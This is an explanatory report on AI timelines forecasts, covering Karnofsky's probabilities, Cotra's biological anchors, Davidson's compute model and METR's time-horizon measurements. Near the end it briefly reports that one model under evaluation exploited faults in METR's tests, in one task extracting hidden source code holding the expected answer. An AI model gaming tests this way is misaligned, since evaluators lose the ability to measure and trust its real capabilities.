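# When could general AI capable of major scientific breakthroughs arrive? Trend extrapolation, expert surveys and the case for the 2060s or later

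## What is being forecast, and what does a date such as 2060 mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive by surveying AI researchers, projecting trends in computing power and running prediction markets. Some ask more specifically when AI will be able to make major scientific discoveries by itself instead of helping people make them. Several forecasts from 2016 to 2022 gave even odds that something like this would happen by about 2060.

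Most forecasts have moved earlier since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that prediction markets and computing-power models now centre on the 2030s, while AI researchers in the latest large survey still put half of the probability after 2047. Language models drafted most of the review, and its four authors directed and checked the work, so it is more useful as a guide to other people's forecasts than as evidence. The dates are hard to compare because the forecasters were often predicting different events.

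### The terms, from least to most demanding

Transformative AI is the loosest of the terms in use. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which wanted a term that covered anything important enough to plan for. Under his more detailed definition, AI can qualify in any one of several ways. It could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. It could take the form of surveillance or weapons powerful enough to drive such a transition. Or it could fulfil "all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans"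 in developing a technology that later drives one. A system could therefore count as transformative while lacking many abilities that people have.

Many readers underestimate the scale of change that "transformative" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser plotted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and noted that the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those during the Black Death and both world wars. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller.

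In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky narrowed the target to PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This could be a single system or a collection of specialised ones. PASTA requires less breadth than AGI because it leaves out law, teaching, management and any other work that research doesn't need. But it is not strictly easier to achieve, since an AI system could handle most intellectual work and still fail at a step that research requires.

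High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter standard. Grace, Stewart and colleagues run a recurring survey of AI researchers through the organisation AI Impacts. Their 2024 paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes manual work such as wiring a house. An older survey used the same name for a weaker condition, AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Karnofsky was referring to this older definition when he called transformative AI the less restrictive idea. Two dates given for HLMI may therefore refer to different events.

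The last term, full automation of labor, is the point at which machines could take over every occupation. As defined, it requires little more than HLMI, because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey nevertheless dated it decades later than HLMI, a gap that Grace and colleagues call surprising and cannot fully explain.

AI that can do every task can also do the tasks of research, so HLMI cannot be more probable than PASTA by any given year. A date for HLMI is therefore a cautious date for PASTA.

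### What discovery adds to passing tests

Whoever sets an exam question has already done much of the scientific work by choosing a problem and establishing its answer. A scientist has to choose a problem that is both worth solving and ready to be solved, form a new hypothesis, design an experiment that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false, and judge whether an odd result is a discovery or a fault in the apparatus. Sarma and colleagues define the automation of research along these lines, as novel work at or above expert level at every stage from forming a hypothesis to running the experiment.

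Two of the difficulties arise even in AI research, where most experiments run on a computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers must manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. A test with fixed questions and immediate marks involves neither difficulty.

Test results may give little warning that AI capable of major scientific breakthroughs is close. Karnofsky imagined AI passing a fourth-grade science exam one year, a fifth-grade exam some time later, then earning a doctorate, and so on at a steady pace up to work worthy of a Nobel Prize, so that anyone could estimate the remaining distance. He did not expect progress to follow this path, and the history of the field supports his doubt. Computers played chess at a superhuman level in 1997, but telling dogs from cats in photographs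 was still the subject of a research contest in 2013. He also described a path on which AI first matches the hardest intellectual feats of insects, then of mice, then of monkeys. On that path, AI might show almost no sign of scientific ability until shortly before it could make major breakthroughs.

Neither high marks nor clumsy mistakes establish how far off AI scientists are. Karnofsky added that AI researchers he knew could look at the same new result and disagree completely about whether it mattered. He looked instead for an underlying quantity that grows more regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models, much as a person who knows the boiling point of water can use a thermometer to predict bubbles before any appear. This method depends on knowing the equivalent of the boiling point, which is the level the quantity must reach before AI can do a scientist's work.

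### Karnofsky's forecast, read as a distribution

Karnofsky singles out research because, he argues, human minds are the scarce input to new technology and their number grows slowly. AI that could do everything researchers do would remove the shortage, since its owners could copy it and run the copies faster. If it could also find better and cheaper ways to build more AI of the same kind, more ideas would lead to more AI researchers, which would produce more ideas. This wouldn't require AI that can do every human job, which is why he thought the debate about AGI was partly beside the point.

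He thought it close to certain that such AI is possible, given continued progress in society and computing. Human brains are plentiful and contain no rare materials, so engineers should at some point be able to reproduce what matters in them. This argument supports the claim that such AI will arrive eventually, but it doesn't help predict the year.

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* puts the probability of arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so each is the chance of arrival no later than the given year. Subtracting each from the next gives the probability of arrival between those two years.

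| Period of arrival | Probability implied by Karnofsky's figures |
|---|---|
| By 2036 | a little over 10% |
| 2037 to 2060 | a little under 40% |
| 2061 to 2100 | about 17% |
| After 2100, or never | about 33% |

The year 2060 is the median of Karnofsky's forecast, the date by which the probability reaches 50%, not the year in which he expected the event. If the 40% probability between 2037 and 2060 is spread evenly, each year gets less than two percentage points, so any single year named in advance would very probably be wrong.

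The first row shows the early tail of the forecast, which the date 2060 alone leaves out. For Karnofsky, much of the forecast's practical importance came from this tail. He had already written in 2016 that a chance of at least 10% within twenty years was important to his case for making AI risk a priority. Someone can believe that an event is probably decades away and still think it likely enough to happen soon that it is worth preparing for.

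The last row is twice the size of the one above it. If the event has not happened by 2060, half of the original probability is left on these figures, with 17 points before 2100 and 33 after. The chance of arrival in the following forty years would then be about one in three. Karnofsky noted that "never" was among the possible answers. This is also why a median makes more sense here than an average, because if there is any chance that the event never happens, the average date of arrival is not finite.

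A single outcome can do little to refute this forecast, because he gave real weight both to arrival as early as 2034 and to reaching the twenty-second century without it. An outcome can still help compare forecasters. If arrival came in 2034, someone who had given a 1% chance of arrival by 2036 would look much worse than someone who had given 10%.

Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (the gamma distribution) through the three points, and then averaged the curves of all respondents. The headline median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Because a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, it cannot represent "never", so a respondent who doubts that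 HLMI will ever come is treated as someone who expects it very late. The HLMI forecast is also conditional. Respondents were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, so the forecast holds only under that condition and does not account for wars or economic collapses.

Other forecasts at the time were close to Karnofsky's median. An early survey of AI researchers gave about a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, and a model of the computing power needed to train a brain-sized AI system gave about 50% by 2055. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check, found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he had drawn on. This is more reassuring about his arithmetic than about the reports, many of which came from Open Philanthropy itself. One of the reports pointed to much later dates, giving transformative AI a 13% chance by 2060 and 20% by 2100.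 It based these estimates only on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, and with how many researchers and how much computing, and ignored the details of the technology.

### Is PASTA too vague to date?

One reader of Karnofsky's series objected that nobody could tell when PASTA had arrived, because its definition does not specify how large the speed-up has to be. The reader added that computers already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that earlier scientists would have considered most of their job, and that going from 90% to 99% automation might take years at an ordinary pace. The reader thought transformative AI was no better defined. The world economy grew far more between 1940 and 2020 than during the Industrial Revolution, so under one interpretation software already qualifies. An earlier paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*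 (2019), similarly calls it "far from obvious" what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would amount to.

Karnofsky agreed that one could not simply ask superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions, to forecast transformative AI. But he thought the concept referred to something important, and he had seen no better description of it.

The objection leaves the definition of PASTA testable in principle, but nobody has much reason to run the test. A laboratory in which AI does 95% of the work while people still choose the questions does not meet the definition as worded, because choosing questions is one of the human activities that research needs. If the people were removed and discovery continued faster than human science ever managed, the definition would be met, although the word "essentially" and the size of the speed-up are somewhat imprecise.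 But as Karnofsky himself had observed in 2016, AI able to work unaided might make even faster progress alongside human scientists, and laboratories would then keep the humans.

Informed observers could thus disagree about the date by several years, perhaps by ten. That is small compared with the spread of Karnofsky's forecast. A straight line between his first two figures puts the 25% point at about 2045, and the 75% point lies somewhere beyond 2100, so the middle half of his distribution spans more than 55 years. A ten-year disagreement hardly alters the claim that the odds are about even by 2060. It matters much more to a forecaster who expects the same event within three years, because the disagreement could be longer than the forecast period.

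Even if everyone agreed that AI had taken over all research, it would not follow that discoveries had become much more frequent. Karnofsky believed this would happen, but admitted that he had not proved it.

### Ability, deployment and results

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products and workflows, and when its effects become measurable in the economy or in national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps between these stages vary. Productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

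In science, the ability date would be roughly when a developer first has AI that could carry out a research programme unaided, even if outsiders don't know about it. The deployment date would be when laboratories hand such programmes over to AI, and the results date would be when other people have confirmed the discoveries. Results can come much later if an experiment or clinical trial takes years.

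Forecasts do not always make clear which of the three they are about. The AI Impacts questions concern ability, and Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nonetheless describe the survey's date for full automation of labor as one that requires deployment, which contradicts the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents read the question the same way. The short definition of transformative AI concerns results, so historians could say when it had arrived, but people living through the early years might not be able to.

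Karnofsky's 2060 date refers to the development of AI, so it is a forecast of ability. Reading it as even odds of a flood of new medicines by 2060 ignores the time needed to deploy the AI and confirm its results. Single breakthroughs could come well before PASTA, because AI that excels at one kind of science may make a major discovery in that field while people still do most of the work in others.

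## How does extrapolating computing power give a date?

The forecast that Karnofsky found most informative when he settled on 2060 came from Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), estimates how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) would be enough to train a transformative AI model, then projects when somebody could afford that much training compute. By transformative she meant, roughly, AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. She released the report as a draft that did not represent Open Philanthropy's view, but it became the best-known forecast of its kind.

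### Six starting points from biology

Nobody can measure the compute needed to train a general AI before one exists, so Cotra estimated it from six biological quantities, which she called anchors. For each anchor, she calculated how much compute training would take with the algorithms of 2020.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to follow. A human brain performs perhaps 1e15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), and a person has lived about 1e9 seconds by age 32, so growing up takes roughly 1e24 operations. That was only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft. But AI models learn much less from each example than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. Cotra therefore raised the estimate about a thousandfold.

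The evolution anchor gives a much higher estimate of the computation needed, because it counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 1e21 animals alive at any moment, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm. That gives 1e25 operations a second, or 1e41 operations over 1e16 seconds.

Three more anchors treat the AI as a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. For these she used a formula:

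training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of working time, about 1e16. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. She put it at about 3e14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α at about 0.8 because existing models had needed more data as they grew. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to work before it gets feedback on whether an attempt succeeded.

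H was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible and split the range into short, medium and long horizons. The medium horizon has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Multiplying that by 1e16 operations a second and about 1e14 examples gives 3e34 FLOP. The sixth anchor, the genome, keeps a horizon of years but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

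| Anchor | Starting point | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after minutes to days | 3e34 | 30% |
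| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after hours to decades | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra also adjusted the lifetime figure, reasoning that if AlphaStar's compute had been enough, some company would already have trained transformative AI. She ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP and gave less probability to amounts up to 1e27, which moved the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28.

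The weights in the last column are her judgement, and she said that other people's intuitions might differ. She thought there was about an 80% chance that the computing power in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone would say a third. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways of giving a model useful feedback after hours instead of months.

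Scientific research may not fit this expectation. If an AI can only learn scientific judgement from the outcomes of finished projects, the long horizon applies and training needs about 3,000 times as much compute as at the medium horizon. If it can learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word of a text and then apply that to research, the short horizon may be enough. Cotra also tried a simple rule for mixing short and long tasks, in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

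### From an amount of compute to a year

To get a date, Cotra needed three more projections. She assumed that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it hits 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a share she compared with spending on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until it reaches a floor 100 to 100,000 times below the 2020 level.

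On these assumptions, a training run in 2025 could use about 4e26 FLOP. The medium-horizon requirement would have fallen from 3e34 to about 5e33 FLOP by then, and the largest runs would reach it in the early 2040s. Cotra repeated this calculation for the whole range of requirements, and the probability for a given year is the share of that range within reach by then. She assumed that the 10% of the range above all the anchors would stay out of reach for the rest of the century, so the probability could not exceed 90% by 2100.

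The report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. Other summaries put the median at 2053 or 2055. Hadshar, in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes these figures as probabilities that the necessary compute would be attainable. Developers would still have to assemble the data and train the AI, so under this model the AI itself should arrive somewhat later.

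In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that her personal median in 2020 was also about 2050. She moved it to 2040 and gave probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The pace of AI research had surprised her, and she had become more hopeful about training on short tasks. Part of the ten-year shift came from lowering her bar for what counts as transformative. However, experiments published in 2022 indicated that the amount of data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters (α = 1 instead of 0.8), so a brain-scale network would need more data, and therefore more computing power, than she had assumed.

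### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. It uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If this year's algorithms reach a given level of performance with a third of the operations that last year's needed, a training run of 1e26 FLOP this year is equivalent to one of 3e26 FLOP with last year's algorithms.

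Cotra had asked when effective compute would cross a single threshold. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. The endpoint is a version of AGI, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson's best guess, in the abstract that Open Philanthropy published, was that AI at the endpoint needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the 20% level.

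He also dropped the assumption that hardware and algorithms improve at a steady rate. According to his summary of the model, he replaced it with semi-endogenous growth models from economics, in which progress depends on research effort and each improvement is harder to find than the last. AI that can do part of the research adds to that effort, so progress can speed up before full automation (a later section examines this feedback). According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Davidson's version moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

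The gradual scale is easier to test than Cotra's single threshold because observers can check along the way how many tasks AI can do at a given level of effective compute. In Cotra's model, they learn little about an anchor until compute reaches it.

### A toy calculation

A toy calculation with round numbers shows what moves the date. Suppose that transformative AI would need 1e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that the largest training run of 2020 used 3e23. The gap is a factor of about 3e10, or 10.5 powers of ten. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the number of years needed is

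log10(required FLOP ÷ current FLOP) ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

In a slow case, spending stays flat while hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years. Effective compute then quadruples every 2.5 years, or grows by about 0.24 powers of ten a year. At that rate, the gap closes after about 44 years, in 2064.

In a fast case, training compute grows fivefold each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.18 powers of ten, and the gap closes in about nine years, in 2029.

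The requirement is the same in both cases, so the 35-year gap between the dates comes entirely from the difference in growth rates. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because neither case includes any limit on chips, power or money. The next table shows the same calculation for each of Cotra's anchors.

| Anchor | FLOP required | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2039 | 2024 |
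| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2051 | 2026 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2062 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2066 | 2029 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2080 | 2032 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2093 | 2035 |

The evolution anchor requires ten trillion times as much compute as the lifetime anchor. Even so, compute reaches the evolution anchor in 2035 under fast growth, four years before it reaches the lifetime anchor under slow growth. Raising the requirement a thousandfold delays the date by more than twelve years under slow growth and about two and a half years under fast growth, so the choice of anchor matters most to people who expect slow growth.

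The first date in the fast column has already passed without transformative AI. If effective compute has grown that quickly since 2020, then either the lifetime anchor is wrong or transformative AI also needed something besides compute.

### How fast has effective compute grown?

Measured growth has been much closer to the fast case. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of at least 3 a year, and one study cited in the report puts the factor at about 6. The table compares these rates with Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025.

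| Yearly growth factor | Cotra's assumption from 2025 | Estimates in Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Spending | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3 to 6 |
| Effective compute (product) | 2.3 to 2.6 | 11 to 23 |

Genewein and colleagues round the lower product down to 10 and warn that the errors in the three factors compound. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar figure of 10.7, which combines 3.6 for training compute with 3.0 for algorithms. Both figures rely heavily on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

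For the years up to 2025, Cotra had allowed for much faster growth in spending. Astral Codex Ten judges that she and Davidson were close on both spending and hardware prices, and puts the overall growth they expected at 3.6 times a year. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to be about 30% a year and Epoch measured at about 200%.

Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who took image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but can't yet work directly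 on reducing the compute needed for a system that doesn't exist. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

Later work found that the rate of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on a simple task like matching AlexNet, while harder tasks left more room for improvement. This helps explain why estimates range from Hernandez and Brown's 1.7 times a year to 6 times a year. Effective compute is therefore an approximation whose size depends on the chosen task. The higher estimates also don't settle Cotra's original worry, because they come from tasks that existing models can do, and nobody has measured how quickly the computing power needed to train an AI scientist is falling.

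Heavy spending has made the forecast less sensitive to the disputed rate of algorithmic progress, the input researchers know least about. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest runs grew about 4 times a year over the past decade. If that growth continues, the toy requirement of 1e34 is met in 2035 with algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year, and in 2028 with progress of 6 times a year. If spending had stayed flat since 2020 and compute had grown only through better hardware, the same two rates would give about 2056 and 2031.

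A slowdown now also would not undo the growth since 2020. At 10.7 times a year, six years of growth cover about 6.2 of the 10.5 powers of ten in the toy example. If growth fell to the slow rate at the end of 2026, the gap would close around 2044 instead of 2064. A date in the 2060s would then depend on a larger compute requirement as well as slow growth. With the long-horizon figure of 1e38, for example, the same slowdown gives about 2061.

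In 2025 John Crox put the new measurements into Davidson's full model. Astral Codex Ten reports that he got AGI in about 2030 and attributes the earlier date to the new growth rates, but Crox also lowered the computing requirement. The central scenario had given full automation of the economy in 2040, and the new growth rates alone brought this forward to late 2034. Crox then assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which cut the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP. That change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028, so the lower requirement mattered about as much as the growth rates. The 2.5% figure was Crox's own estimate, and he admitted that it was hard to support with data.

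An early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, mainly the assumption that computing hardware would keep getting cheaper, and that her algorithmic forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Two years after the model's release, Marius Hobbhahn reran it with faster algorithmic progress. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he gave a median for AGI of 2030 or earlier, while Cotra's model had given dates that early less than a 10% chance. He also objected that Cotra had entered key growth rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the final distribution too narrow. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test the assumptions of such models as thoroughly as they test climate models, and note that this independent checking does not yet exist.

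### Do estimates based on the brain constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He doubted that biological quantities indicate how much compute an artificial system needs, since engineers may achieve the same ability in an entirely different way. He also expected new methods that would not fit a smooth rate of algorithmic progress. Engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and no trend in the cost of earlier machines would have predicted when it became possible. He argued that if existing AI methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

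Cotra's side replied that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years, which they took as a sign of stability. Yudkowsky was unimpressed. *Bio Anchors*, an unofficial index of the Astral Codex Ten essay, paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biologically inspired estimate that puts AGI thirty years away. The forecast may be stable because it is right, or because it barely responds to evidence.

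Events up to 2026 support part of each position. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new method has overturned the existing approach and that larger training runs have kept producing better models at a fairly predictable rate, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late an estimate. He had allowed for the existing approach succeeding quickly, and it did. He was also right that the anchors have little effect on the date. Forecasters moved their estimates from the 2050s to around 2030 largely by changing other inputs, and Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly have changed Cotra's result.

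Karnofsky argued that critics had misread the anchors' purpose. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that most of the critique targeted assumptions about the development of transformative AI that the report explicitly does not make. His follow-up, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, presents the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he argued that even the most demanding anchors might come within reach this century, and that reaching them would strongly suggest that transformative AI was feasible.

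This defence depends on the evolution anchor being a ceiling, and Cotra gave two main reasons to think it probably is. The whole of AlphaStar's training used less computation than her estimate for one second of animal evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the jellyfish-like creatures that evolution began with. Natural selection was also wasteful, because animal populations were much larger than an efficient search would have needed and survival depended heavily on luck. She still left a 10% chance that even this much compute would not be enough, and thought 25% defensible. For instance, the usual training methods might get stuck on poor solutions and fail to find a suitable model at any scale.

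If compute keeps growing, this kind of upper limit on the compute required can be evidence against the view that transformative AI is centuries away. It does not support a forecast of the 2060s over one of the 2030s, because the true requirement could be anywhere below the limit.

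## How does extrapolating measured AI ability give a date?

Because nobody knows how much compute an AI scientist needs, some forecasters instead extrapolate from what AI can already do. Most of them use measurements by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. They called this length the model's time horizon. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, so the time horizon is not how long the AI itself works.

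### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's task suite of early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact on the web, and a longer one training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The human timings come from skilled professionals who average about five years' experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks it used a time supplied by an expert, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

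An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter value at which p is 80%.

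Suppose each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours then has even odds at 12 hours, two-to-one odds at six hours and four-to-one odds at three hours. Four-to-one odds are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is three hours. On a 48-hour task, it would succeed 20% of the time.

The 50% figure is an average over very different tasks. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

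METR (2026) published the following estimates in January, when it introduced the suite.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

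Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, so the values in the table are slightly out of date.

### From a doubling time to a date

The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated doubling time depends on the year the fit starts. In METR's January figures, it is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Many forecasters now use about four months.

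A doubling time and a target are enough to calculate a date:

date = start + doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Nobody knows which horizon an AI scientist would need. This report uses 20,000 hours, roughly ten working years, as a stand-in for a major research programme. Getting there from 12 hours takes 10.7 doublings, a factor of about 1,670. Counting from February 2026, the horizon would reach 20,000 hours in 43 months, in September 2029, if it doubled every four months, and in May 2032 if it doubled every seven.

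| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 | September 2029 |
| 7 months | spring 2028 | mid-2030 | May 2032 |
| 12 months | late 2029 | mid-2033 | late 2036 |
| 44 months | early 2040 | early 2053 | 2065 |

For AI time horizons to reach the 20,000-hour mark as late as 2065, they would have to double about every 44 months, a doubling time more than six times the longest METR has measured. Alternatively, the trend could break. If horizons kept doubling every four months until they reached one working year in mid-2028, each later doubling would have to take about eleven years to delay the 20,000-hour mark until 2065.

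The choice of target has a fairly small effect on the date. Doubling the target to 40,000 hours delays the date by one doubling time, or four to seven months. Even a target a thousand times higher adds about ten doublings, or a little over three years at the four-month rate.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend in the same way to a working month and a working year. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, but the range reflects only which models the fit includes, not uncertainty about METR's tasks. The paper calls its dates an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues, not a forecast.

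The dates above are best read as estimates of when AI could carry out very long, well-specified software projects. AI that could do this might still be unable to make discoveries, because METR's tasks, like exam questions, leave out choosing a problem and establishing what counts as a solution.

### How reliable are the long horizons?

The measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most here. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The formula extends the trend to tasks more than a thousand times longer than METR could measure reliably. This gap is hard to fill because timing people on a ten-year task would take ten years.

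Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR has since moved to longer tasks. It published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The update also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered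 none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to what a scientist does when choosing an experiment, but there are too few of them to establish a separate trend.

Even within the range that METR can measure, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed results for 26 AI models and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily at other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models' horizons grew through the easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, which may partly explain the very short doubling time in fits that begin in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian do not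 dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

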